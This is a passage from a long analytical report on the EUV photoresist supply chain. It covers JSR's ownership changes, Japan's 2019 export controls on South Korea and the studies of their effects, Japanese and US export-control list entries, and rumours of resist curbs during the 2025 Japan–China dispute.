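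Without a liquid developer, the lines are less likely to collapse. The fab can also control the film's thickness by changing the deposition time. Lam would supply the machines, and another company outside Japan could supply the tin compound. A simple tin compound in a sealed container may keep longer than a finished resist, which would make stockpiling easier.

Dry resist is still a tin resist, and the wafer still has to travel to the scanner and back, so the resist may share some of other tin resists' sensitivity to air. The dry process requires a fab to change its equipment as well as its resist, so a fab is most likely to adopt it for a layer where ordinary resist is failing.

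### Which chipmakers use it

Metal oxide resist has so far captured little of the EUV resist market. Dorney and colleagues described its use in volume production as limited in 2025. In mid-2026, LaPedus wrote in *The Latest News In Lithography* that it had struggled to gain wide adoption and that chipmakers still tended to use chemically amplified resist. He listed Intel, Samsung, SK Hynix and TSMC as evaluating both types for High-NA.

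Memory makers are closest to using metal oxide resist in production. SK Hynix began developing it with Inpria in 2022, according to JSR's *Inpria Co-Developing Metal Oxide Resist with SK hynix*. Tom's Hardware says SK Hynix and Samsung reportedly plan to use it on selected layers of their 1c DRAM. Samsung prints only six or seven layers of that memory with EUV, so the first orders would be small. None of these reports confirms that either company already sells memory made with the resist.

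Makers of AI processors have less reason to adopt metal oxide resist soon. TSMC intends to keep using standard EUV scanners through its 1.4 nm generation in 2028, printing the finest layers in several exposures. Tom's Hardware concludes that the largest opportunity for metal oxide resist at TSMC will come only with the following generation. Chipmakers may therefore use the resist to print layers of the memory beside an AI processor years before they use it for the processor itself.

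### How JSR came to own the alternative

Inpria began work in Corvallis, Oregon, in 2007. By early 2020 it had opened a high-volume plant to support the first production orders, according to a company statement carried by ANSA (2020). Six years later its customers were still evaluating the resist, so even a company with a working product and its own plant could not quickly displace the established chemistry.

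JSR had taken part in two of Inpria's funding rounds and already owned 21% of the company when it agreed to a $514 million takeover (JSR, 2021). Inpria's chief executive, Andrew Grenville, said JSR would contribute its experience in quality, manufacturing and dealing with customers, the experience a start-up most lacks when it tries to qualify a resist. The deal put the leading alternative to Japanese resist under Japanese ownership. But JSR kept Inpria's headquarters in Oregon (JSR, 2021), so the United States still has jurisdiction over what Inpria makes and develops there.

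Lam remained an independent rival, and Inpria sued it in a Delaware court in 2022. In September 2025 the companies dropped the case and agreed to license patents to each other. JSR (2025) says the licence is non-exclusive, which normally leaves each side free to make similar deals with others. JSR and Lam also plan to combine JSR's resists with Lam's etching and dry deposition. In 2026 JSR made a similar agreement with Entegris, an American supplier of chip materials. According to LaPedus, they will end their challenges to each other's patents and explore joint work on resist recipes, tin compounds and filters clean enough for metal oxide resist.

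These agreements make it easier to produce metal oxide resist outside Japan, because Lam and Entegris no longer risk losing their business to a lawsuit by Inpria. They also give JSR a share in the American version if it succeeds. But a licence doesn't include everything a company knows about making a resist reliably. The published accounts omit the financial terms and whether either side could cancel.

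### Why the state bought JSR

JSR itself proposed the sale to the state. Its chief executive at the time, Eric Johnson, said it contacted Japan Investment Corporation (JIC), a fund overseen by the trade ministry, in November 2022. Asahi Shimbun's *JSR、業界再編の「促進役」目指す 産業革新機構の買収に賛同発表* reports that he argued Japanese materials companies were duplicating one another's investments while the cost of staying competitive kept rising. JSR had tried to grow through mergers without much success, and Johnson expected partners to come forward more readily if the government backed the company.

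JIC offered about ¥900 billion for JSR, planning to invest ¥500 billion of its own money and borrow the rest. Shareholders with 84% of the votes had accepted by April 2024, according to Jiji Press' *Govt-Backed JIC's Tender Offer for JSR Successful*. The stated aim was to make the industry more competitive by reorganising it. In C&EN's *JSR to be taken private by Japanese government* (2023), Takahiro Shinada of Tohoku University suggested that the purchase may also have been meant to prevent a foreign takeover, since the weak yen had made Japanese companies cheap.

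That explanation is plausible, but JIC didn't give it, and JSR hardly needed rescuing. Reuters' *Shares in Japan's JSR untraded on surprise possible buyout* noted that JSR was profitable and had already restructured, so the purchase risked criticism as government overreach.

The reorganisation of the resist industry didn't happen under JIC. JSR bought Yamanaka Hutech, a maker of high-purity chemicals, but did not merge with another major resist maker. It spent much of the period repairing its finances. JSR made an operating loss of ¥209 billion in the year to March 2025, mainly because of its life sciences business, and a profit of ¥40.5 billion the following year, according to Toyo Keizai's *三井化学がJSRを1.8兆円で買収*.

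### The sale to Mitsui Chemicals

JSR had planned to return to the stock market after five to seven years. Instead, on 9 November 2026, Mitsui Chemicals agreed to buy it for ¥1.84 trillion ($11.6 billion). The price includes ¥447.9 billion of debt and other items, so the shares cost ¥1,392 billion, about 54% more than JIC offered in 2023. The ¥1.84 trillion total is not directly comparable with JIC's ¥900 billion offer, which did not include debt.

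JIC considered seven or eight potential buyers. Shogo Ikeuchi, who runs its investment arm, told reporters that his main criterion was whether the buyer could support Japan's chip industry in five or ten years, according to CNA. Toyo Keizai reports that he also weighed policy, price and the prospects for further mergers. The other potential buyers named in the press, Fujifilm and Mitsubishi Chemical, were Japanese too. Fujifilm already makes EUV resist, so its purchase of JSR would have removed a competitor. Mitsui makes pellicles and other chip materials but isn't among the established makers of EUV resist, so chipmakers should keep the same number of suppliers.

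Mitsui's president, Satoshi Ichimura, said that China was catching up fast and that he wanted to bring Japanese companies together to compete abroad, according to Jiji Press. He is open to further mergers and alliances. If these included another resist maker, Japan's industry might gain money for research, but chipmakers would have fewer alternative suppliers.

Investors objected mainly to the price and the debt. Mitsui's market value was ¥664.6 billion, little more than a third of what it agreed to pay. Infobae's *Una química japonesa pagará USD 11.600 millones por JSR* (2026) puts the price at 16 times JSR's expected earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation, which implies earnings of about ¥115 billion. Mitsui's shares fell by as much as 15% during the day, according to UDN's *三井化學併購砸120億美元 分析師質疑綜效 股價一度重挫15%*, and closed about 8.5% lower. They had lost more than 10%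 the week before, when Reuters named Mitsui as the buyer.

Mitsui will take out a bridge loan of ¥1.64 trillion and replace part of it by selling up to ¥150 billion of new shares. The Development Bank of Japan, a government lender, will invest another ¥200 billion. At an illustrative rate of 2%, interest on the bridge loan would be about ¥33 billion a year. Mitsui hopes combining the businesses will add ¥40 billion to annual profit, but only by fiscal 2035. JSR's existing profit can help pay the interest, though JSR also needs money for new resists and plants. Ikeuchi cautioned that owning both companies' materials would not produce large gains immediately.

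Mitsui plans to reduce its debt within three years, partly by selling JSR's life sciences unit. If the chip market weakens before then, Mitsui may have to choose between repaying lenders and building new resist plants. A delay in JSR's investment could affect chipmakers more than the change of owner.

The sale still needs approval from competition and foreign-investment authorities. JSR has warned that these reviews could delay or prevent it, according to Libnanews' *Mitsui Chemicals signs acquisition of JSR* (2026). Mitsui expects to complete the purchase between October 2027 and March 2028. Mitsui Chemicals' *IR News* (2026) lists no further investor announcements about JSR up to 17 November.

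### Plants abroad, inputs from Japan

JSR is moving some production closer to its customers. Its metal oxide resist plant in Cheongju, South Korea, is due to start mass production by the end of 2026, but JSR (2024) says the plant will carry out only the final production step and quality testing. The same announcement includes plans for a new metal oxide resist research centre near Tokyo.

JSR's plant in Yunlin County, Taiwan, a joint venture with Wah Lee Industrial and LCY Chemical, will at first make resists other than metal oxide for TSMC. In the longer term, JSR intends the plant to concentrate on metal oxide resist. JSR has not disclosed exactly what the plant will do, so it is unclear how much the Taiwanese partners will learn about the chemistry.

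The tin compounds may continue to come from Japan. TrendForce's *Japan Ramps Up Photoresist Investment for 2nm Chips* (2025) reports that the Japanese chemical maker Adeka is spending ¥3.2 billion to make metal compounds for these resists in Ibaraki, north-east of Tokyo, from April 2028 at the earliest. According to the same article, TOK's new South Korean plant won't open until 2030 and will supply resist for chip packaging, so it may add little to the supply of EUV resist.

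If Japan banned exports of resist materials, supplies from Inpria in Oregon might keep the Cheongju plant running, provided JSR makes enough there and the US government allows the shipments. JSR hasn't said how it divides the earlier production steps between Japan and Oregon, so nobody outside the company can tell whether the plant could keep running for weeks or for years under a ban.

Even a plant with its own supply of tin compounds would depend on JSR's researchers for new recipes. It would therefore protect existing production better than a chipmaker's next process. The plant would also give the host government some leverage, since South Korea or Taiwan could restrict exports from its territory.

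The Japanese government can also influence JSR through ownership, though the sale to Mitsui weakens this influence. JIC owns all of JSR and can appoint its management. After the sale, Mitsui will hold all the votes because the Development Bank's stake will become non-voting preferred shares. The government could still use subsidies, loans and informal pressure. It could not simply order a plant in Korea to stop production, but it might persuade the parent company in Tokyo to withhold materials or technical help.

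The United States is the best prospect for a supply outside Japan. Lam has the dry process, Entegris is working on the chemicals, and Inpria has more than a decade of experience in Oregon, although a Japanese company owns and controls Inpria. These companies do not yet provide a second source for the resists used to make today's AI processors. A chipmaker would first have to qualify the new resist layer by layer, and TSMC has no pressing need to do so while its present resists still work.

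## Japan's 2019 controls on exports to South Korea

In July 2019, Japan began requiring a separate licence for each contract to sell EUV resist and two other materials to South Korea, the home of Samsung and SK Hynix. It granted none for the first five weeks. Resist shipments then resumed, and chip production apparently never stopped, but the dispute lasted almost four years.

### From bulk to individual licences

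Japan's Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) announced the change on 1 July, and it took effect three days later. Besides resist, it applied to hydrogen fluoride, which chipmakers use to etch and clean wafers, and to fluorinated polyimide, a plastic for flexible displays. Baker McKenzie (2019), a law firm, told clients that the rule also covered related technology, and that exporters would have to apply to METI's head office instead of its regional offices.

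Until then, a Japanese company with a bulk licence could ship to South Korea for up to three years and checked its customers itself. Under the new rule, METI checked them too. CISTEC's *On the Update of the Application of Export Controls* (2019), a guide by a Japanese non-governmental centre for export control, lists the documents an exporter had to submit. They included the contract and a certificate in which the customer promised not to use the material for military purposes or pass it on without consent. METI's standard period for a decision was 90 days. Its licences were valid for six months, according to a later CISTEC presentation, *On the Revision of Japan’s Application of Export Controls* (2019).

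Less than 1% of resist needed a licence, according to CISTEC. METI applied the rule only to materials already on its control list, and the resist entry on that list follows the Wassenaar Arrangement, an agreement among exporting countries on goods with military uses. The entry covers resists designed for wavelengths from 1 nm up to, but not including, 193 nm. This range includes EUV resist but excludes resist for the most advanced DUV scanners, which use 193 nm light.

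The rule was much broader for hydrogen fluoride. The chemical is a raw material for the nerve gas sarin, so a separate agreement on chemical and biological weapons covers it, and most of the high-purity grades that chipmakers buy are on the list.

METI also took South Korea off its "white list" of countries eligible for the simplest licensing, effective 28 August. This sounded more sweeping but mattered less, because exporters with strict internal controls could still use other bulk licences for almost everything except the three materials.

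### Security or retaliation

METI cited a loss of trust between the two countries, according to the news agency BSS, and "inappropriate incidents" that it declined to describe. CISTEC, which defends the measures but doesn't speak for the government, listed events that may have prompted the decision. Korean chipmakers had sent about 4,000 tons of hydrogen fluoride to their own factories in China in 2018, apparently including Japanese material that Japan had licensed only for use in South Korea. South Korea had found 156 illegal exports of sensitive goods since 2015, two of which involved hydrogen fluoride. Korean trade data recorded nearly 40 tons of etching gas returned to Japan, supposedly because it was defective, while Japanese data recorded only 120 kg arriving.

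South Korea saw the controls as retaliation after its Supreme Court ordered Japanese companies in 2018 to compensate Koreans for forced labour during the Second World War. Japan maintained that a 1965 treaty had settled such claims. South Korea called the controls a "politically motivated, disguised restriction on trade", according to the South China Morning Post.

The security explanation fits hydrogen fluoride better than resist, since none of the incidents CISTEC describes involved resist. The timing of the controls and the way they ended also suggest that the court rulings played a part. The two motives are compatible, since Japanese officials may have had real concerns about hydrogen fluoride and chosen to act on them when relations were bad.

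### Five weeks without shipments

Japan approved no shipments of the three materials to South Korea between 4 July and 8 August, according to The Korea Times' *Japan approves chip material export to Seoul* (2019). METI's chronology dates the first individual licence to 8 August. That licence was for EUV resist. *Imec jv said to be supplying photoresist to Samsung* (2019), citing the Japanese newspaper Nikkei, reports that the resist was believed to come from Shin-Etsu.

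The first shipment would last Samsung about three months. Japan approved a second on 19 August, enough for six months, according to Korean media reports cited in *Samsung secures 6 months' worth of photoresist amid trade restrictions* (Matei, 2019). SamMobile, which published the article, later said Samsung had two months' stock left before the second shipment. Samsung therefore had enough EUV resist for eight or nine months by late August. Resist usually expires within a year of production, so Samsung could hardly have used much more.

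Chipmakers also seem to have stocked up on resist that needed no licence. *The Impact of Export Controls on International Trade* (Makioka and Zhang, 2024) shows that South Korea's total resist imports from Japan jumped sharply in July 2019. EUV resist made up little of these imports, and METI was not approving any exports of it. KEI's *Disrupting Supply Chains* uses a survey of Korean companies to explain such caution, noting that businesses can worry when they are unsure of getting even small amounts of a highly specialised product they need.

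Japan approved exports of hydrogen fluoride more slowly than those of EUV resist. By 1 November it had issued three licences for EUV resist, each after 30 to 40 days, and two for hydrogen fluoride gas, after 50 to 90 days. It had not yet approved any exports of the liquid form, according to CISTEC.

South Korea's trade ministry reported no lost production, saying on 10 October that it knew of no actual damage. Asia Economy's *No Major Damage Reported... Ultimately, Both Countries Lose the Game* reported much the same a year after the controls began. CISTEC, which quotes the ministry's statement, wanted to show that the controls were harmless. But the South Korean government was complaining about them at the World Trade Organization (WTO), so it had good reason to publicise any losses.

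### The Belgian route

While Samsung waited for licences, it could buy EUV resist from Belgium. JSR and imec had set up a joint venture there in 2016, the EUV Resist Manufacturing & Qualification Center, majority-owned by JSR's Belgian subsidiary (imec, 2016). The Korean newspaper ETNews reported that Korean chipmakers used resist from the venture to cover their shortage.

Trade data support this report. Makioka and Zhang estimate that the value of South Korea's resist imports from Belgium rose by 947.5% in the third quarter of 2019 because of the controls. Most of the increase came from a higher price per kilogram, not a larger quantity. In 2018 South Korea had paid an average of only $5.52 a kilogram for Belgian resist, far too little for EUV grades, which cost $3,500 to $4,400. A shift from cheap resist to EUV resist would explain the change. (This EUV price is seven to nine times the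 one that Digital Today reports.)

South Korea had bought about $320,000 of Belgian resist a month in 2018. The estimated rise of 947.5% would add about $3 million a month, enough for 700 to 870 kg of EUV resist. At 2 ml per wafer, that would coat one layer on at least 350,000 wafers. This calculation is rough because the estimate compares Belgian resist with other products and doesn't measure the increase directly. But it suggests that the Belgian plant could meet much of Samsung's need when EUV production had only just begun.

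JSR, a Japanese company, could keep supplying this resist to its South Korean customer from Belgium because Japan's new rule covered only exports from Japan to South Korea. The rule also didn't cover any Japanese ingredients the Belgian plant needed, since those were shipped to Belgium. To close the route, the Japanese government would have had to restrict exports to Belgium too, or put pressure on JSR. SamMobile warned in 2019 that the government might object, but South Korea's imports from Belgium were still unusually high in 2021.

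### What the trade studies found

Makioka and Zhang compare the change in Japan's exports of the three materials to South Korea with the change in its exports to other countries and in its exports of similar chemicals. Their monthly data run from January 2018 to May 2021. This comparison should remove the effects of events that hit all trade with South Korea, or all trade in a material, at the same time. Their model estimates a coefficient β for each quarter, which converts into a percentage as follows:

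change = (e^β − 1) × 100%

For hydrogen fluoride in the third quarter of 2019, β is −3.44, equivalent to a 96.8% fall in trade. To test whether chance could explain this, the researchers repeated the calculation 1,000 times as if the controls had applied to other products or countries. The fall in hydrogen fluoride was larger than almost all of these placebo effects. A second statistical method gave the same pattern. In an earlier version of the study, Makioka and Zhang (2023) reported a fall of 87.9%. The exact figure therefore depends on the details of the method, but in both versions most of the trade disappeared.

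| Material | Japan's share of South Korean imports, 2018 | Largest other source | Change in Japanese exports to South Korea, third quarter of 2019 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hydrogen fluoride | 32% | China, 63% | −96.8% |
| Photoresist, all types | 88% | United States, 7% | No clear change |
| Fluorinated polyimide | 21% | United States, 26% | No clear change |

The result for resist doesn't rule out an effect on EUV resist. Trade statistics put all photoresists in one category, and EUV grades made up less than 1% of the quantity. Their share of the value could have been larger, because they cost about 25 times as much per kilogram as the average resist South Korea bought from Japan. Even so, a five-week gap in EUV shipments could easily go unnoticed in the total, especially when customers were stockpiling other resists.

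The study also found effects on chipmaking equipment, with South Korea's imports falling by 98.6% from the Netherlands and 97.4% from Germany in the third quarter of 2019. Makioka and Zhang suggest that chipmakers may have postponed purchases because they couldn't be sure of getting the materials to use with the new machines. These figures look unreliable because the earlier version of the study put the falls at 54.7% and 72.6%, demand for memory chips was weak at the time, and a quarter's total can change greatly depending on when a few very expensive scanners arrive.

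They also estimate a 724.8% rise in South Korea's equipment exports to China in the same quarter as the controls. Because chipmakers plan new production lines long before the equipment arrives, the rise more likely reflects decisions made before July 2019 than Korean chipmakers moving some production to China in response to the controls.

### Why South Korea replaced hydrogen fluoride first

Makioka and Zhang's estimates give a rough idea of how Japan's shares of South Korea's imports changed. South Korea's total imports of hydrogen fluoride stayed about the same, so if imports from Japan fell by 96.8%, Japan's share dropped from 32% to about 1%. It had recovered little by 2021. For resist, if imports from Belgium rose as estimated and nothing else changed, Japan's share fell only from 88% to about 81%, and Belgium's rose from under 1% to about 8%. Since JSR controls the Belgian plant, the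 share supplied by Japanese-owned companies would hardly have changed.

South Korea already had other sources of hydrogen fluoride when the controls began. China was its largest supplier, and imports from Taiwan and the United States rose after the controls. Some of the American material may have been Japanese, because Japan's exports of hydrogen fluoride to the United States also rose. Korean companies made the chemical too, but had to make it purer. In January 2020 the South Korean government announced that Soulbrain, a Korean chemical company, could mass-produce high-purity hydrogen fluoride. Samsung said in September 2020 that it had begun to use Korean hydrogen fluoride in part of its production.

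Hydrogen fluoride is a single compound that chipmakers judge mainly by its purity, so a new plant has a known target. A resist is a secret mixture that the supplier has adjusted to one customer's process, so a rival must develop its own recipe and then get it qualified. TOK said developing a new resist took up to two years, according to the Taipei Times (2019).

Licensing also gave chipmakers more reason to replace hydrogen fluoride, because they had to wait months for it and any future dispute about chemical weapons could delay deliveries again. By contrast, Japan approved EUV resist within 40 days. Dawn reported that in December 2019 Japan granted one exporter a bulk permit to sell photoresist to one Korean customer for up to three years. METI said the two companies had a good record and denied that an upcoming summit between the two countries' leaders had influenced the decision.

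### New suppliers of EUV resist

Dongjin Semichem made the most successful Korean attempt to replace Japanese EUV resist. No Korean company made an EUV resist before 2019, but Dongjin already mass-produced resist for both kinds of DUV light. It sped up its EUV work after the controls began. According to ETNews' *Samsung Hwaseong plant passed final approval*, Dongjin used its own DUV scanner for part of the development and imec's EUV equipment in Belgium for the rest. It also hired specialists, and Samsung actively supported it.

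In September 2021, Jang still credited Dongjin with only a DUV resist in *Japan Accelerates Semiconductor Process Market Share... Domestic Technology Still 'Scarce'*. Dongjin's EUV resist then passed final approval at Samsung's Hwaseong plant, and Samsung was using it in mass production by December 2022, according to ETNews (2022). Dongjin therefore needed more than two years from the start of the controls to qualify one resist, despite long experience, government backing and a customer that wanted it to succeed. A company without these advantages would probably take longer.

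The American chemical company DuPont announced in January 2020 that it would invest $28 million in Cheonan, South Korea, partly to make EUV resist. The plant would give Samsung a supplier whose location and ownership were both outside Japanese jurisdiction. But ASML had charged $120 million for a single EUV scanner ten years earlier, more than four times DuPont's planned investment, so the plant would still have needed outside equipment for testing.

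Japanese companies also expanded in South Korea to keep their customers. TOK already had a plant there and offered to raise its output, according to Wccftech's *Japan Stalls Vital Chemical Exports To South Korean Chipmakers*. ETNews reported that JSR considered making DUV resist at Ochang, where it had a display materials plant, even though the controls didn't cover DUV resist. JSR's new metal oxide resist plant at Cheongju and TOK's planned packaging resist plant continue this shift, but neither yet gives South Korea a complete EUV resist supply independent of Japan.

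Neither Samsung nor its suppliers publish each supplier's share of Samsung's EUV resist purchases. Global estimates give a rough upper limit, since they leave only 10% to 15% of the world market for Dongjin, DuPont and all other suppliers outside the three Japanese leaders. Dongjin's share could be larger at Samsung than worldwide, but it is still far from replacing the Japanese suppliers.

JSR's purchase of Inpria in 2021 offset some of South Korea's progress, because Samsung and SK Hynix had both invested in the American company.

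### How the controls ended

South Korea challenged the three-material rule at the WTO on 11 September 2019, but not its own removal from Japan's white list. A week later it removed Japan from its own list of favoured countries. After two rounds of talks, it suspended the WTO case on 22 November. It resumed the case in June 2020 because the two sides had not resolved the matter, according to Moon in *Met Japan's demands, explained 'faithfully and sufficiently'*.

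South Korea argued that Japan's rule caused its importers unnecessary delays, costs and uncertainty, and so broke WTO rules on trade restrictions. Japan replied that it had only returned South Korea to the normal procedure, as Third World Network reported. It also relied on Article XXI of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, which lets countries restrict trade to protect their essential security. On 29 June 2020, Japan used its right to block South Korea's first request for a panel of experts, according to The Japan Times' *Japan blocks South Korean WTO request* (2020). The United States partly supported Japan's position, saying that the WTO should not judge measures based on national security, according to a summary of the meeting in antidumping.vn's *Panels established to review Indian tech tariffs, Colombian duties on fries* (2020).

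The WTO set up a panel a month later, but the two governments settled before it ruled, so it remains unclear whether WTO law allows a government to restrict resist exports in this way. CISTEC objected to South Korea's case on practical grounds, noting that South Korea also used bulk licences for favoured countries and individual licences for others, so a ruling against Japan could have undermined its own system.

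In March 2023 the South Korean government proposed that Korean companies compensate victims of forced labour. The two countries immediately agreed to discuss restoring the old export rules, and South Korea halted the WTO case, according to Inquirer's *S.Korea to halt WTO dispute process while discussing Japan’s export curbs*. After three days of talks later that month, Japan agreed to lift the controls and South Korea agreed to withdraw its complaint. On 23 March, METI's *Circular Notice on Partial Amendment to the Circular Notice* (2023) made all three materials eligible for bulk licences again and returned the handling of applications to METI's regional offices. Japan put South Korea back on its list of favoured countries that summer.

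### Leverage and its cost

The case that Japan had real leverage starts with the effects of changing one licensing procedure, which halted shipments for five weeks and sent Korean executives to Japan to look for supplies. The South Korean government responded with a plan to invest 7.8 trillion won (about $6 billion) over seven years in domestic production of 100 strategic products, and in 2020 it extended the list to 338. Japan did not publicly refuse any resist licence, and it lifted the controls only after South Korea had proposed a way to resolve the dispute over forced labour.

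It is harder to show that the controls produced that offer. South Korea made the offer three years and eight months after the controls began, under a new president who wanted better relations with Japan. By then Samsung had been receiving resist for years, and South Korea had replaced most Japanese hydrogen fluoride. Any pressure to make a concession would have been greatest in the summer of 2019, when South Korea refused.

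The evidence that the controls hurt Japanese companies comes mainly from hydrogen fluoride and related chemicals. Makioka and Zhang followed four Japanese suppliers whose sales in Japan fell by about 15% in total over the three years to 2021, with successive annual falls of 2.6%, 2.3% and 10.3%. Average sales at their South Korean affiliates were 55.7% higher in 2019 to 2021 than in the previous three years, and sales at four Korean rivals, including Soulbrain, were 38.7% higher. But the comparison has no control group, demand for chip materials was growing anyway, and none of the eight companies is an established maker of EUV resist.

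Baek, Hayakawa and Park (2026), in *Firm Responses to Export Controls*, used data on Korean listed companies to study the competitors the controls created. Companies that could make the restricted materials added production capacity and sold more, but did not increase their spending on research. Government subsidies raised profits but had no clear effect on research. Adding capacity suits a material like hydrogen fluoride, which Korean companies already knew how to make. It would help less with EUV resist, for which they first needed a new recipe.

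Japan's losses in resist were small. Dongjin became a competitor and Japanese companies moved some production abroad, but they kept most of the market, perhaps partly because Japan resumed deliveries quickly. A longer halt would have hurt Samsung more, but it would also have given Samsung a much stronger reason to buy from Dongjin and DuPont.

The episode is therefore weak evidence of what a complete ban would do. Samsung had enough stock for eight or nine months by late August 2019, while Dongjin's resist took more than two years to qualify. If Japan had refused every licence and stopped the Belgian supply, Samsung could have faced more than a year without enough EUV resist, even if it had qualified Dongjin's resist somewhat faster in an emergency. Such a ban would do more damage today because Samsung prints many more layers with EUV than it did in 2019.

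## Export controls and the Japan–China dispute

In 2019 Japan needed only three days' notice to restrict EUV resist exports to South Korea, because the material was already on its export control list. EUV mask blanks are on the list too, and in 2023 Japan added pellicles and several EUV tools. But China's chipmakers print with DUV light, and most of the resists they buy in quantity are not on the list. When Japan and China fell out over Taiwan in November 2025, rumours spread that Japan had stopped shipping resist to China. A year later nobody had confirmed a ban, while China had openly restricted trade with Japan several times.

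### What the control lists cover

Each member of the Wassenaar Arrangement writes the common control list into its own law. The members include Japan, the United States, the Netherlands, Germany and South Korea, but not China or Taiwan. The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Control Lists* dates the latest amendments to December 2025 and notes that they may take effect at different times in different countries.

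Japan's version is an ordinance of the trade ministry, METI. In the 2020 text on Japanese Law Translation, a government website, entry 19 of Article 6 covers any resist optimised for wavelengths above 1 nm and below 15 nm, which includes EUV at 13.5 nm. That includes metal oxide resists, which harden when exposed to light, as well as positive resists. From 15 nm to just under 193 nm, the entry covers only positive resists.

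The two main DUV resists fall just outside these limits. ArF resist, named after the argon fluoride laser, works at exactly 193 nm, and KrF resist (krypton fluoride) works at 248 nm.

The entry for mask blanks also excludes DUV blanks, which lack the required reflective multilayer of molybdenum and silicon. To be covered, a blank must also be designed specifically for EUV and comply with the industry standard SEMI P37.

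The US entry for blanks, 3B001.j, has almost the same wording, according to a copy in Westcon-Comstor's *Annex a ECCN categories*. American law also separates the two kinds of resist. EUV resist falls under 3C002, while 3C992 covers positive resists for wavelengths between 370 and 193 nm, according to a list published by the shipping insurer Standard Club. Entries numbered in the 990s generally carry lighter controls.

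| Item | Japanese ordinance, Article 6 | US list |
| --- | --- | --- |
| EUV resist | Entry 19, before 2023 | 3C002 |
| EUV mask blanks | Entry 17-3 (17-2 until July 2023) | 3B001.j |
| EUV pellicles | Entry 17-2, since July 2023 | Covered by the October 2023 rules |
| Tools that make EUV pellicles, coat EUV masks with the multilayer, or coat, bake and develop EUV resist | Entry 17, since July 2023 | Covered by the October 2023 rules |
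| Tools that inspect EUV blanks and masks | Entry 17, since July 2023 | Covered by the October 2023 rules |
| ArF and KrF resist | Outside the wavelength limits of entry 19 | 3C992, if positive |
| DUV mask blanks | Outside entry 17-3 | Outside 3B001.j |

The resist entry lists the finished resist and wafers coated with it, but not the polymers and photoacid generators used to make the resist. The next entry in the 2020 text lists very pure compounds of aluminium, gallium and indium, but not tin. A Japanese ban that followed these entries would block exports of finished EUV resist but might still allow exports of ingredients to plants in South Korea or Taiwan. METI could close this gap by listing the ingredients.

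Know-how is easier to control. METI says that the ordinance also covers the technology needed to design or make goods listed in Article 6. A Japanese company that wants to send an EUV resist recipe to a foreign plant may therefore need permission even if it ships no resist.

### What Japan added in July 2023

The United States restricted sales of advanced chips and chipmaking tools to China in October 2022 and revised the rules a year later. The US Commerce Department's export control bureau (BIS) published the revision in *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023), where it gives the aim as limiting China's military modernisation and its ability to violate human rights. The US government asked Japan and the Netherlands, the other main producers of chipmaking tools, to take similar steps.

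METI published 23 additions to its export control list on 23 May 2023, and they took effect on 23 July. They cover eleven kinds of film-deposition machine, four lithography items, three items each for etching and cleaning, and one each for heat treatment and inspection. METI said the additions were meant to complement the Wassenaar list and took account of other countries' controls. It was probably hard to agree on such controls within Wassenaar, because it decides by consensus and Russia is a member.

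Only five of the 23 entries in METI's ordinance are specific to EUV. The entry for machines that coat, bake or develop EUV resist mainly affects Tokyo Electron, the one for inspection machines Lasertec, and the one for pellicles Mitsui Chemicals. The American firm Veeco makes the machines that deposit the multilayer, so Japan's entry for them matters mainly when one leaves Japan, for instance if Hoya moved one to its plant in Singapore.

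For China, the most important of the four lithography items was a DUV scanner. The ordinance tests a scanner with the same formula that gives its resolution, but with a fixed value of k₁:

k₁ · λ / NA ≤ 45 nm

The older entry sets k₁ at 0.35, which gives the best DUV scanners, with an NA of 1.35, a calculated resolution of 50 nm and leaves them uncontrolled. The 2023 entry sets k₁ at 0.25, which lowers the figure to 36 nm and brings them under control. A 193 nm scanner is now controlled if its NA is at least about 1.07. An NA above 1 requires water between the lens and the wafer, so the 2023 rule as first written covered the better water-immersion scanners but no dry ones. Scanners with wavelengths below 193 nm, including EUV, were already on the list.

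Exporters found some of the new entries unclear. In comments on the draft, CISTEC asked whether a machine that handled both ArF and EUV resist would be covered. It also asked METI to limit the inspection entry to machines "specially" designed for EUV masks, but METI did not add the word. CISTEC saw little point in controlling EUV pellicles, since a pellicle is useless without an EUV scanner and a mask works without a pellicle. That objection was fair if the aim was to limit China's current production, but the control makes more sense as a way to stop China from collecting the parts of an EUV process before it has a scanner.

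CSIS's *Updated Japanese Export Controls on High-Performance Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* points out that the rules apply to every destination, although much of the press described them as aimed at China. In practice, they restrict exports to China much more heavily. Jiji Press' *半導体規制、7月23日施行 対中輸出を念頭* (2023) reports that exports to China need individual licences, while 42 countries and regions, including South Korea, Taiwan and the United States, qualify for simpler procedures.

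In September 2024, METI changed the thresholds for seven of the 23 items, including the DUV scanners but none of the five EUV items, according to its briefing for exporters. It also added quantum computers, certain electron microscopes for imaging chips, and the technology for making chips with the newest type of transistor to the list. METI amended the list again in May 2025, partly to adopt changes agreed under the Wassenaar Arrangement.

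### The Taiwan remarks and the resist rumours

On 7 November 2025, Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, told parliament that Chinese action against Taiwan could prompt a Japanese military response if it also threatened Japan's survival. Her predecessors had avoided discussing such a case in public. China demanded a retraction, advised its citizens not to visit Japan, and on 19 November moved to block Japanese seafood again, according to Hindustan Times' *How Japan PM’s Taiwan remarks sparked a year-long rift with China*.

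That same week, posts on Chinese social media claimed that Canon, Nikon and Mitsubishi Chemical had suspended resist shipments to China. The claim was doubtful from the start because, as Asia Times noted, Canon and Nikon make lithography machines and Mitsubishi Chemical makes a raw material for resist. The posts described slow approvals, late deliveries and reduced technical support rather than a formal ban, which made them harder to disprove.

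Stock speculators appear to have spread the rumour. Between 19 and 24 November, shares in Anhui Guofeng New Materials rose by 46.5%, and shares in the parent company of the resist maker Beijing Kehua rose by 14.1%. But not every company with a resist business gained.

A more plausible version followed in early December. TrendForce's *Japan Rumored to Curb Photoresist Exports as China Targets 40% Self-Sufficiency* (2025) cites a report in Taiwan's Commercial Times that Shin-Etsu and TOK, which both make resist, had paused ArF shipments to certain Chinese fabs. But according to people in the industry cited in the report, Shin-Etsu was short of KrF capacity and had limited supplies to smaller Chinese customers, who mistook this for a political move.

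Minoru Kihara, the chief cabinet secretary and the government's main spokesman, said that as far as he knew Japan had made no such change to its trade controls. 自由財經, a Taiwanese financial news site, reported his answer, citing Reuters. He was speaking about government policy, so a company could still have sent less resist to some customers for its own reasons.

### China's measures against Japan

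China imposed official restrictions and broadened them during 2026. On 6 January it banned exports of dual-use goods (those with both civilian and military applications) to Japanese military users and for any purpose that would strengthen Japan's armed forces. According to reports that month, it was also limiting sales of rare earths and rare-earth magnets to Japanese companies more generally.

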